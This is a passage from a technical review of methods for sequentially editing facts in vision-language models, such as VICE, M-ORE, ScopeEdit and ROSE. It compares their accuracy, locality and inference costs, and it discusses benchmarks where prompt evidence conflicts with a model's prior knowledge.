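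Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, compared ten successive MEND updates to BLIP-2. Early edits changed different weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in similar directions. The similarity faded slowly as edits got further apart in the sequence, so even distant edits interfered with each other.

A memory-based editor doesn't overwrite anything, but each entry it adds could match an unrelated question. If an unrelated question had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given entry, independently of the others, it would match at least one of 1,000 entries 9.5% of the time and at least one of 10,000 entries 63% of the time. Real entries resemble one another, so false matches should cluster on the same questions, and the error rate should grow more slowly than this. A question that belongs to one edit can also retrieve the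 entry for another, such as a neighbour's cat instead of the owner's.

### VICE: stored edits with image summaries

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*) designed VICE for long series of edits. It combines a gate like SERAC's with a prompt like IKE's, as Zheng and colleagues had suggested, and leaves the vision-language model's weights unchanged.

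When an edit arrives, VICE first has a model describe the edit's photograph in three lines. The first line gives the visual evidence relevant to the question, the second lists distracting objects, and the third contrasts the two. The prompt includes the question but not the new answer, and it instructs the model not to answer the question. Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 for this, so the summaries don't depend on a stronger model.

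VICE then retrieves demonstrations from a training set by sentence similarity, as IKE does. Each has an image summary, a new fact and a question with its proper answer. IKE has three kinds of demonstration, and VICE has five:

| Demonstration | Image summary | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Edited image | Same as in the edit | New |
| Text update | Edited image | Reworded | New |
| Image update | Another image of the same thing | Same as in the edit | New |
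| Text retain | Edited image | Unrelated, with no image of its own | Original |
| Image retain | Unrelated image | Unrelated | Original |

The memory entry holds the edit's image, question, answer, summary and demonstrations. At question time, CLIP converts the incoming image i and question x into vectors, and a small trained network, the scope head h_ψ, maps them to a single vector z of length 1. VICE compares z with the corresponding vector z_m of every entry m:

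$$z=h_\psi(\text{CLIP}(i,x)),\qquad \rho=\max_m z^\top z_m$$

If ρ is at least 0.65, the model receives the best entry's demonstrations, summary and new fact, followed by the question and its photograph. Otherwise it receives only the question and photograph.

In the cat example, the prompt doesn't include the owner's photograph, though the summary partly makes up for this. As with MSCKE, the answering model can't compare the two photographs, and a summary that mentions a grey cat on a sofa would fit many cats. The system therefore relies mostly on the scope head to tell the owner's cat from a neighbour's.

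Wang and colleagues train that head with two losses. Let z_q be the vector of a training question, a_j the vectors of the edits in the same batch, and a* the edit to which the question belongs. Questions inside an edit's scope get the first loss and questions outside every edit's scope get the second:

$$\ell_{in}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_q^\top a^*/0.07)}{\sum_j\exp(z_q^\top a_j/0.07)},\qquad \ell_{out}=\max\left(0,\;\max_j z_q^\top a_j-0.5\right)$$

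The first loss makes the right edit more similar to the question than the other edits are. The second penalises similarity above 0.5 between an unrelated question and any edit.

Every question inside a scope comes with an image. Text-only questions appear in training only as unrelated examples, with zeros in place of the image vector, so the head can reject them whatever they are about. That makes VICE's perfect text locality less impressive, and it could be a problem for personal facts. If the owner types "When does my cat get her tablet?" without attaching a photo, the head may reject the question because it was trained to reject text-only questions.

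### Results after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits

The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5 in per cent, and its last three columns are scores after 1,000 edits. Wang and colleagues ran fine-tuning and VICE themselves. They copied the other scores from *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LiveEdit, an editor that stores each edit as a small module of extra weights.

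| Benchmark | Editor | Reliability, 1 edit | Reliability, 100 | Reliability, 1,000 | Text generalization | Image generalization | Image locality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E-VQA | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 76.4 | 60.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 29.5 |
| | MEND | 91.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | SERAC | 89.3 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 15.7 |
| | LiveEdit | 94.3 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 96.4 |
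| | VICE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| E-IC | Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 38.3 |
| | MEND | 92.8 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 51.0 | 80.6 |
| | SERAC | 88.2 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 49.0 | 16.7 |
| | LiveEdit | 82.2 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 99.8 |
| | VICE | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 60.9 | 99.9 |
| VLKEB | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 75.9 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 37.3 |
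| | MEND | 92.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | SERAC | 89.8 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 15.0 |
| | LiveEdit | 96.4 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 100.0 |
| | VICE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 98.3 |

MEND was a strong competitor to IKE on single gesture edits because it preserved unrelated answers, but its reliability on E-VQA falls to 3.6% after only ten edits. Plain fine-tuning loses accuracy more gradually. SERAC's reliability also drops on captions and entities, so keeping the weights fixed isn't enough to preserve old edits.

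VICE does much better on reliability, but its image generalization on E-IC captions falls as the memory grows, from 79.6% with one edit to 77.9% with 10, 74.0% with 100 and 60.9% with 1,000. Reliability stays at 98.9%. Adding edits changes neither the model nor the entries already stored, so the loss must come from retrieving other entries. The captioning edits that Li and colleagues print all have the prompt "A photo of...". If that holds throughout E-IC, retrieval can tell edits apart only by their images.

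Gestures pose the same problem because questions about them also share their wording. A user might store only a few dozen signals, and the loss at that size is small on captions. But two officials in similar uniforms look more alike than two random captioned photographs, so confusion could begin with fewer stored examples. The high image generalization on VLKEB is less relevant here because its pictures show many different entities.

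VICE doesn't lead on every measure. LiveEdit does slightly better on reworded E-VQA questions. With MiniGPT-4, it also does better on reworded VLKEB questions after 1,000 edits, scoring 89.9% against VICE's 83.0%.

### The demonstrations, the summaries and the threshold

Wang and colleagues removed parts of VICE on E-VQA, again with LLaVA-1.5. These are the results after 1,000 edits, as proportions:

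| Version | Reliability | Text generalization | Image generalization | Image locality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full VICE | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| No scope head | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| No image summaries | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| No demonstrations | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The fall to 0.32 without demonstrations is surprising if the prompt still contains the new answer, because the new fact alone was enough for most reworded questions in Zheng and colleagues' tests. LLaVA-1.5 may need the demonstrations to produce a short answer, or the ablation may have removed the edit along with the demonstrations. In either case, the result is better evidence about this prompt format than about whether stored facts need demonstrations in general.

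Without summaries, the largest drop is on reworded questions, which use the same photograph as the edit. The summaries must therefore do more than help the model recognise new pictures. They may make it clearer that the new fact concerns the photograph the model is shown.

Removing the scope head hardly affects the edits but lowers image locality to 0.76. With a single stored edit, locality without the head is 0.85, so CLIP's untrained similarities produce false matches even with one entry, and more entries make the problem worse. The trained head keeps locality at 0.98 or above in both cases.

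The threshold also affects VICE's scores. At 0.50, VICE scores 98.4% on image generalization but only 75.0% on image locality, because it applies edits too freely. At 0.65, the scores are 96.9% and 97.2%. At 0.85, image generalization drops to 65.3% because VICE rejects too many new pictures of edited things. Wang and colleagues chose 0.65 from this sweep and kept it for the other benchmarks.

They also measured retrieval separately from the final answers. On E-VQA, VICE ranked the right edit first for 97.3% of questions with a new picture and wrongly rejected 3.1% of them. It wrongly accepted 5.7% of unrelated picture questions. Image locality is still about 98%, so many of the wrongly accepted questions probably got the same answer as before, unless the two tests used memories of different sizes.

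The main reservation is that Wang and colleagues trained a separate scope head for each benchmark. As with MSCKE, MMEdit's easy locality test may overstate how well the gate works, because a head trained on E-VQA could learn to recognise the style of the unrelated questions instead of which questions an edit should affect. The 98.3% image locality on VLKEB is better evidence because the test there is harder. An assistant would need one head for gestures, pets, products and ordinary questions, and Wang and colleagues did not test a mixed memory of this kind.

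### Updating weights without overwriting earlier edits

Three weight-updating methods from 2026, M-ORE, ScopeEdit and ROSE, try to stop new updates from changing the layer's response to earlier edits. Let g_t be the ordinary gradient for edit t and k_s the vector that entered the layer during an earlier edit s. M-ORE starts from this problem:

$$\Delta W_t=\arg\min_{\Delta W}\;\lVert\Delta W+\eta g_t\rVert_F^2+\sum_{s<t}\lVert\Delta W k_s\rVert^2$$

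The first term keeps the update close to an ordinary gradient step. The second penalises any change to the layer's output on the earlier vectors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta W_t=-\eta\,g_t\,(I+C_{t-1})^{-1},\qquad C_{t-1}=\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^\top$$

The inverse matrix is called a preconditioner. It shrinks the update along directions that earlier edits used and leaves perpendicular directions alone.

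Suppose the layer has one earlier edit, for the corner-kick signal, and the offside edit comes next. Their vectors k and u both have length 1 and overlap by 0.9. Up to the step size, an ordinary update pushes the offside question with strength 1 and the corner-kick question with strength 0.9. With the preconditioner, these become

$$u^\top(I+kk^\top)^{-1}u=0.595,\qquad u^\top(I+kk^\top)^{-1}k=0.45$$

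The protection halves the disturbance to the corner-kick answer but also weakens the offside edit. If a larger step restores the edit to full strength, the disturbance rises to 0.76, not much below the original 0.9. At an overlap of 0.1, the protection barely weakens the new edit. The method should therefore work best on a series of unrelated facts and less well on signals that look alike.

M-ORE applies this rule within a small, fixed set of directions in each layer, which keeps the stored matrix from growing. It also keeps separate statistics for the language layers and the projector that passes image features to them, because the image features are much larger in scale and would dominate combined statistics. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the projector's mean output is 51.5, compared with 10.0 to 25.5 for typical language layers.

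Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, then tested whether M-ORE's successful edits carried over to reworded questions and new pictures without changing unrelated answers. Only 62.2% did. Of the rest, 28.6% failed to carry over, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems. Their revised editor, ScopeEdit, splits each update into a part that is always active and a part that is meant to carry the edit over to new pictures and wordings. A gate strengthens the second part when the edit's image and text vectors have similar directions and lengths. This gate works only while the edit is being written, and unlike VICE's gate, it doesn't check later questions against the stored edits.

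The results for LLaVA-1.5 with 100 edits, in per cent, are:

| Benchmark | Editor | Reliability | Text generalization | Image generalization | Image locality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E-VQA | SERAC | 87.7 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 20.8 |
| | IKE | 38.9 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 11.2 |
| | LiveEdit | 90.2 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 |
| | M-ORE | 97.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| | ScopeEdit | 92.5 | 96.1 | 84.2 | 91.4 |
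| E-IC | SERAC | 73.4 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 25.9 |
| | IKE | 78.8 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| | LiveEdit | 78.5 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 96.8 |
| | M-ORE | 94.6 | 93.3 | 78.7 | 89.7 |
| | ScopeEdit | 95.4 | 94.7 | 86.4 | 92.3 |

IKE's 38.9% on E-VQA seems to reflect a poor match between this prompt and LLaVA-1.5. It can't result from accumulated edits, since IKE handles each edit separately. With BLIP-2, IKE scores 83.5% on the same test, and VICE reaches 100% with LLaVA-1.5. Beating this version of IKE is therefore weak evidence for weight updates over prompting. M-ORE's and ScopeEdit's advantage on new pictures in captioning is more interesting, since VICE scores 74.0% there after 100 edits.

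But the scores may not measure whether a model retains earlier edits. According to the formulas in the M-ORE paper, Li and colleagues score each edit immediately after making it, and the ScopeEdit experiments follow the same procedure. Locality compares the model with its state just before the latest edit, not with the original model, so a badly damaged model can score well on locality if the latest edit changes little. MEND, for instance, has a reliability of 1.1% on E-VQA after 100 edits but an image locality of 61.7%.

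ScopeEdit's lead over M-ORE is also doubtful, because two papers report different scores for M-ORE. On E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5, the ScopeEdit paper reports averages over five measures of 92.6% for ScopeEdit and 90.1% for M-ORE, but the earlier paper reported 93.1% for M-ORE. The discrepancy is larger on newer models. For image generalization on captions with Qwen3-VL, the ScopeEdit paper reports 73.8% for ScopeEdit and 65.4% for M-ORE, but the earlier paper reported 80.5% for M-ORE. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

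Li and colleagues also ran a test on VLKEB that evaluates the model after a window of consecutive edits, and it includes portability. With LLaVA-1.5 and 100 edits, the scores were:

| Editor | Reliability | Text generalization | Image generalization | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning (last language layer) | 72.3 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 11.8 | 28.9 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 70.3 | 98.6 | 1.9 | 41.1 |
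| M-ORE | 93.3 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| ScopeEdit | 94.5 | 87.3 | 91.4 | 51.2 | 60.7 |

SERAC reproduces more edits, but the two weight-updating methods lead by nearly 20 points on portability, which is measured with questions that depend on an edit. This is the best evidence in these experiments for putting knowledge into the weights. It counts mainly against SERAC, whose gate opened for almost every picture question, because the test includes neither IKE nor VICE. Wang and colleagues don't report portability. SERAC's reliability here is far above the 72.3% they took from the LiveEdit paper for 100 VLKEB edits, so its results depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

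### Hybrids that store or select weight changes

Some editors avoid overwriting by storing weight changes separately and selecting among them for each question. LiveEdit makes a small low-rank module for each edit, uses the question's image and text to choose the relevant modules, and combines their effects. Retrieval can still fail, much as it does in a text memory. LiveEdit's reliability on captions falls from 82.2% to 72.8% over 1,000 edits.

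*MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) both retrieves stored image and text evidence from an external memory and trains separate LoRA adapters for visual and textual edits. Another component connects the two kinds of edit when a question needs both, such as when the model must recognise a newly taught face and then use an edited fact about that person. The offside edit also has a visual part, the pose, and a textual part, the rule.

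ROSE is a hybrid too, although its main idea concerns the weight update. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, leave the original model frozen and edit a copy of one layer. They collect directions from earlier edits in a matrix Q with perpendicular columns and remove those directions from each new gradient:

$$g\leftarrow g-gQQ^\top$$

In the example with an overlap of 0.9, this reduces the disturbance to the corner-kick answer from 0.9 to zero but also leaves the offside edit with only 19% of its strength. ROSE can compensate by taking up to 25 training steps per edit. A second rule limits changes to the half of the weights that have already moved furthest from their original values.

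Each edit can add two directions to Q, one for the image and one for the text. The edited layer in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 11,008 inputs, so after about 5,500 edits there might be no free directions left. Song and colleagues suggest discarding less important directions when the space fills up, but that would remove some of the protection for old edits.

For each question, ROSE compares the image and text with stored averages from earlier edits and uses the edited layer only when they are similar enough. Even then, it changes only the output values on which the edited and original layers differ most. After 1,000 edits, its scores with LLaVA-1.5 compare with VICE's as follows:

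| Benchmark | Editor | Reliability | Text generalization | Image generalization | Image locality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E-VQA | ROSE | 97.6 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 95.5 |
| | VICE | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| E-IC | ROSE | 90.7 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| | VICE | 98.9 | 92.8 | 60.9 | 99.9 |
| VLKEB | ROSE | 95.2 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| | VICE | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 98.3 |

VICE leads on every measure except new pictures for captions, where ROSE is 11 points ahead. That exception matters because captions are the closest of the three to gestures. ROSE may do better there because all its edits share one layer, so it doesn't have to pick a single entry once the gate opens, as VICE does. If VICE picks the wrong entry, it gives the model the wrong fact.

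In an ablation on VLKEB, Song and colleagues removed each of the two protections separately. Without the projection away from earlier edits, reliability after 1,000 edits drops from 95.2% to 78.7%, while image locality falls only from 88.4% to 85.5%. Removing the gate instead leaves reliability at 92.0% but cuts image locality to 26.0%. In this system, the weight update preserves old edits and the gate keeps them from affecting unrelated questions. The gate also becomes less accurate as edits accumulate, with image locality falling from 98.7% after one edit to 95.3% after 100 and 88.4% after 1,000.

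*WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tests text-only editing with more than 500,000 question-answer pairs built from changes to the knowledge base Wikidata. At that scale, specialised editing methods did worse than retrieving the facts or continuing to fine-tune the model on them, and retrieval worked best. The facts have named subjects, which makes retrieval much easier than it would be for a raised flag or an unnamed cat.

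## Calculated and measured inference costs

VICE and M-ORE both keep working over long series of edits, but they use computing time at different stages. A weight update takes computing time once, when someone makes the edit, and later questions take the same time as before. Storing an example takes little time, but it lengthens the prompt for every question that uses it. Some editing methods also need training before the first edit, and the edits take up storage.

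The table lists these four costs separately for T edits. LiveEdit, which retrieves a small module of extra weights for each edit, is the example of retrieved adapters. The step counts and training limits come from Chen and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5.

| Editor | Preparation | One edit | One question | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 25 training steps | Same as before | No growth |
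| MEND | Up to 200,000 training iterations | One gradient, transformed by the editor networks | Same as before | No growth |
| SERAC | Up to 200,000 training iterations | Add an entry | Search, then an answer from one of two models | T entries and two small models |
| IKE | Encode a corpus of sample edits | Retrieve demonstrations | Longer prompt | T texts and the corpus |
| LiveEdit | About two days of training on one A800 GPU | One pass through the model and a module generator | Search and a small matrix calculation | T modules |

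SERAC can use less compute on an edited question than on an unedited one, because a smaller counterfactual model can answer the edited question. Chen and colleagues used OPT-125M for this, which is about a fiftieth the size of LLaVA-1.5's language model.

### Sixteen demonstrations in LLaVA-1.5

The computation IKE needs per question depends on a few properties of the model. LLaVA-1.5 resizes each photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives (336/14)² = 576 visual tokens. The images, text and answer must together fit within its context of 4,096 tokens.

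The model also keeps an attention cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens for each new word. In the version with 7 billion parameters, each of the 32 layers stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers per token. At 16-bit precision a number takes two bytes, so one token needs

$$32\times2\times4096\times2\text{ bytes}=524{,}288\text{ bytes}=0.5\text{ MiB}$$

Sixteen demonstrations of 60 text tokens each therefore add 960 tokens and 480 MiB of cache. This hardly slows the writing of the answer. The GPU has to read about 13.5 GB of weights for every new token anyway, and the extra cache adds only about 4% to that. Most of the added time comes before the first word, when the model processes the demonstrations. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, this takes

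$$2\times6.7\times10^9\times960\approx1.3\times10^{13}\text{ operations}$$

If each demonstration also includes a photograph, the total is 16 × (576 + 60) = 10,176 tokens, about two and a half times the context length. The question, its photograph and the new fact might take 700 tokens, which leaves room for only five such demonstrations.

VICE avoids the problem by putting written summaries in the prompt instead of photographs. If a summary takes 60 tokens, sixteen demonstrations with summaries need 1,920 tokens and 960 MiB, which fits easily. Writing each summary takes one extra model call, made when the edit or demonstration enters the memory.

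Other models can fit more images in their context. BLIP-2 represents an image with 32 tokens, so sixteen demonstrations with images would take 1,472 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a much longer context than LLaVA-1.5. It also needs less cache, about 56 KiB per token, because groups of attention heads share their stored vectors, so it could hold the same 10,176 tokens in about 560 MiB. For newer models, then, the main drawback of image demonstrations is processing time.

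### Does the cost grow with the number of edits?

In the M-ORE paper, Li and colleagues object that editing without changing the weights takes more computation or storage as edits accumulate. They say storage grows in proportion to the number of edits. Search time does too if the system checks every entry, but it grows only logarithmically with an approximate index.

Storage and search requirements grow with the number of stored edits, but most of the computation for each question goes to processing the inserted demonstrations. If the system inserts only the best-matching edit, the demonstrations take 960 tokens whether the memory holds ten edits or a million. Li and colleagues' comparison lists search under time per edit, although search happens at every question and a weight update happens only once.

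The index is small. A vector of 256 numbers at 32-bit precision takes 1,024 bytes, so a thousand edits take about 1 MB and a million take about 1 GB. Comparing a question with one entry takes about 512 operations, so searching a million entries takes about 0.5 billion, compared with 13 trillion for processing the sixteen demonstrations. A search would take as many operations as processing the prompt only if the memory held about 25 billion entries.

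Two designs need much more computation as the number of stored entries grows. One is an option that Mitchell and colleagues describe for SERAC, a classifier that reads the question and a stored entry together, so it can't compute the entries' vectors in advance. With BERT's 110 million parameters and 60 tokens per pair, checking a thousand entries would take about as many operations as processing the sixteen demonstrations, and a million would take a thousand times as many. The other design inserts every stored fact into every prompt. At 60 tokens per fact, LLaVA-1.5 would run out of context after about 57 facts, even without demonstrations. This design is still reasonable for a user with a handful of pets and possessions, and it avoids retrieval errors.

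Retrieved adapters take more space than text. Chen and colleagues report about 160 KB per edit for LiveEdit with LLaVA. This matches the dimensions they give, since two 4-by-4,096 matrices and two routing vectors of length 4,096 hold 40,960 numbers, or 160 KiB at 32-bit precision. At that size, a thousand edits take about 164 MB and a million take about 164 GB.

M-ORE's storage doesn't grow with the number of edits. With the settings Li and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5, its matrices for the seven edited language layers take up about 224 MB at 32-bit precision. LiveEdit's modules take up less space than that until there are roughly 1,400 edits.

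Storage also grows with the number of users. The last language layer of LLaVA-1.5 has about 202 million parameters. If a service fine-tuned that layer separately for each of a thousand users, it would have to store about 405 GB of weights at 16-bit precision. Storing a few paragraphs of text per user instead would take a few megabytes in total.

### Measured edit times and the break-even point

In the ScopeEdit paper, Li and colleagues timed five weight-updating editors on LLaVA-1.5 with one H20 GPU. Chen and colleagues timed LiveEdit on an A800. The last column of the table below, based on these times and the calculation above, shows the number of questions after which an edit has taken less total time than putting sixteen text demonstrations in the prompt with every question.

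If a weight update takes E seconds and the demonstrations add c seconds to each question, the weight update takes less total time after more than E/c questions. Assuming each GPU runs at half its peak speed, c is about 0.175 seconds on the H20 and 0.083 seconds on the A800.

| Editor | GPU | Seconds per edit | Questions until cheaper |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LiveEdit, excluding training | A800 | 0.32 | 4 |
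| M-ORE | H20 | 0.892 | 6 |
| ScopeEdit | H20 | 0.930 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | H20 | 1.433 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning, alignment module | H20 | 3.715 | 22 |
| AlphaEdit | H20 | 88.275 | 505 |

Fine-tuning the alignment module probably takes longer because the gradient must pass back through the whole language model to reach it. AlphaEdit, originally an editor for text-only models, restricts each update to directions that protected knowledge doesn't use, and computing that restriction takes most of its time. The times and peak memory for M-ORE and ScopeEdit stay nearly flat as edits accumulate.

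These measurements don't include MEND, SERAC or IKE, so the cost of prompting here is an estimate. A longer prompt would favour weight updates. For example, VICE-style summaries make the demonstrations twice as long and roughly halve the break-even points.

If the system has a gate, only questions about the edit use the longer prompt. An owner who asks about the cat's tablets once a month would take nine months to use as much extra compute as fine-tuning the last layer. Without a gate, every question uses the longer prompt, even one about Peru, so the owner could reach nine questions in an afternoon. A correction to a traffic sign that thousands of people ask about would justify a weight update almost immediately.

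LiveEdit needs two days of training before it can make edits, which is as long as processing the demonstrations for about two million questions. Spread over a thousand edits, the training adds 173 seconds to each, more than 500 times as long as making the edit. A company could train the editor once for all its users, but an owner who wants to edit a model for one cat could not justify the training time.

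Most of these editors differ by a second or two of GPU time per edit. The choice between them should therefore usually depend on accuracy, unless an assistant handles very many questions or runs on weak hardware.

### Shorter and reusable prompts

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* measures the inference cost of IKE's prompts on text-only models and reduces it by varying the number of retain demonstrations. A small network scores the candidate demonstrations, converts the scores into probabilities and keeps the candidates whose probability is above a threshold. During training, the language model answers after each demonstration is added, and the network receives a reward of 1 for the edited answer and −1 for any other. If an added demonstration turns a right answer wrong, the threshold rises, which shortens later prompts.

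The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below, with scores as percentages and times in seconds per test iteration. An iteration probably covers several questions, since a single prompt of this length should take much less time.

| Prompt | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers kept | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New fact with a short introduction | 61 | 34 | 43 | 1.99 |
| IKE | 76 | 67 | 76 | 6.52 |
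| Best-ranked half of the retain demonstrations | 86 | 71 | 78 | Not given |
| Dynamic selection | 89 | 81 | 66 | 3.81 |

Dynamic selection cuts the time by 41.6% and reproduces more edits, but it leaves fewer unrelated answers unchanged. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, too, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged falls from 57% to 46%. This is probably because the reward depends only on the edited answer, so the network isn't trained to keep demonstrations that protect other answers. Using the best-ranked half looks like a safer choice for gestures, where editing one signal must not change the meaning of a neighbouring one. The test had only 100 edits, so small differences between the rows mean little.

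The network also needs training, which took about two hours for five passes over 300 sample edits with Llama 3.1 8B. Saving 2.71 seconds per iteration would recover that time after about 2,700 iterations.

Another approach, from *Towards General Continuous Memory for Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), compresses each example's image and text into eight vectors. A copy of the vision-language model with small trained additions processes the example, and a small transformer condenses the copy's output into the vectors. The original model then receives these vectors before the question, and its weights stay unchanged.

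Their items average 643.7 tokens, close to the 636 tokens that an image demonstration takes in LLaVA-1.5. Compressing sixteen LLaVA-1.5 demonstrations would replace 10,176 tokens with 128 vectors, which need 64 MiB of attention cache. Training the compressor took up to 20 hours on one H100 GPU.

Compression may also improve accuracy. On InfoSeek, a benchmark of factual questions about pictures, adding ten retrieved items as ordinary tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 22.5% to 18.2%. An untrained version of the compression method, which reuses the model's internal representations of the items, raised it to 28.6%. Long prompts don't always lower accuracy, though, since ordinary retrieval improved the older Qwen2-VL's scores on all three benchmarks in the same experiment.

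Wu and colleagues tested encyclopedia knowledge, not edits. Their experiments don't test whether the vectors can carry a false offside rule strongly enough to override what the model had learned, or enough visual detail to distinguish the owner's cat from another grey cat, as these edits would require.

Prefix caching avoids reprocessing the start of a prompt without changing the prompt itself. A token's entries in the attention cache depend only on the tokens before it, so a server can reuse them whenever a prompt starts with the same text. IKE's demonstrations and new fact come before the question, so their entries can be reused. The user's photograph has to come after them, because a different photograph at the start would change all the later entries.

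If the server keeps the 480 MiB for the sixteen demonstrations in ordinary memory and copies it to the GPU at 25 GB per second, each copy takes about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.175 seconds to process the demonstrations on the H20. Excluding the initial processing of the demonstrations, fine-tuning the last layer would then take less total time after 72 questions about the same edit instead of 9.

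Each edit has its own demonstrations, so keeping the caches for a thousand edits would take about 469 GiB of storage. One shared set of demonstrations would need only one cache, but IKE did much worse on neighbouring facts when its demonstrations didn't match the edit. A server could instead keep caches for the edits that users ask about most and process the others when needed.

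## Tests with conflicting prior knowledge and misleading backgrounds

The standard questions test an edit under fairly easy conditions. The offside edit also has to work when the model already knows another meaning for the signal, and the new answer has to depend on the official's pose, not on the stadium behind him.

### Evidence against an existing belief

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when the prompt contradicts their prior knowledge. Its benchmark, MMKC-Bench, has 1,573 items, of which 757 concern recognising an entity, 669 facts about an entity and 147 visual semantics. The visual-semantics items come from the similarly named MMKE-Bench and cover everyday gestures, body actions, emotions and symbols, with no separate category for referee signals.

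Jia and colleagues first ask each question without any evidence and record the model's own answer. They then add a picture with a false description, such as an OK gesture described as a sign of rejection, and ask again. The multiple-choice version offers the original answer, two false ones and an unrelated one. These are the results for visual semantics, in per cent:

| Model | Question format | Old answer | Answer from the evidence | Neither |
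|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Multiple choice | 71 | 21 | 8 |
| | Open-ended | 13 | 48 | 39 |
| InternVL3-8B | Multiple choice | 70 | 26 | 4 |
| | Open-ended | 27 | 15 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | Multiple choice | 61 | 30 | 9 |
| | Open-ended | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that vision-language models favour stored knowledge over information in the prompt. Averaged over all items, every model does give the old answer more often in both formats, but visual semantics makes up only 9% of the items. On open-ended questions, Qwen averages 44% old answers and 40% answers from the evidence, even though it clearly favours the evidence on visual semantics. The multiple-choice format may also favour the old answer by listing it as an option.

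The models usually detect the contradiction. When Jia and colleagues asked only whether there was a conflict, the three models answered yes for 72% to 89% of the contradictory visual-semantic items. Qwen and GPT-4o mini also answered yes for about a third of the items without a conflict, so some of their correct answers come from a general tendency to report conflicts.

In open-ended questions about people, Qwen accepted a false birth year 88% of the time but a false occupation only 27% of the time. A gesture's basic meaning may resist change more, as occupations did, than the place where play restarts. If so, the penalty spot would be easier to teach than the pose's new meaning, but MMKC-Bench doesn't test this.

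Jia and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 generally kept their old answers more often. Jia, Du and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro in the version published in 2026 and reached the same overall conclusion. Stored examples could therefore work less well in large models. But a model that rejects a false description of the OK gesture is behaving sensibly. An edit differs from a random false statement because someone has authorised it, and the experiment as described includes no instruction to treat the evidence as authorised.

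### Pictures in the question and in the evidence

A user who asks about a gesture will usually supply a photograph, but the stored edit is mostly text. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested this combination with celebrities, buildings and artworks. They put a false statement in the prompt, then either named the entity in the question or showed a picture of it. They used only cases where the model could identify the entity and had learned the true fact.

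For celebrities' occupations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the old answer 25.6% of the time when the question named the person and 60.7% when it showed the person. For birth years, it kept the old answer only 2.1% of the time either way. Gemma 3 27B shows little sign of the gap that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has for occupations.

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. When the question contains a name, the model's early layers connect it to the false statement, which weakens the feed-forward layers that would otherwise supply the remembered fact. Recognising a face takes more layers, so the model retrieves the remembered fact before it connects the face to the false statement. To check this, they blocked attention from the entity's tokens to the false statement. Answers about named entities shifted strongly towards the old fact, while answers about pictured ones changed little.

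Step-by-step reasoning did little to close the gap, but adding more image information to the prompt reduced it. This is a reason to store an edit's photograph along with its text. The experiment also complicates the finding about model size. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of old answers fell from 60.7% to 21.6% for the occupations of pictured celebrities, but rose from 34.8% to 55.5% for the countries of pictured buildings.

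Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, changed the form of the evidence instead. They gave 13 models passages that contradicted the models' own answers, either as text or as an image of the same text. They kept a question only if the model had given the same answer five times without evidence. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

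Lee and colleagues report the difference between the two rates and also that difference divided by their sum, from which the rates themselves follow. For ConflictQA, a dataset with passages written by language models, they are approximately:

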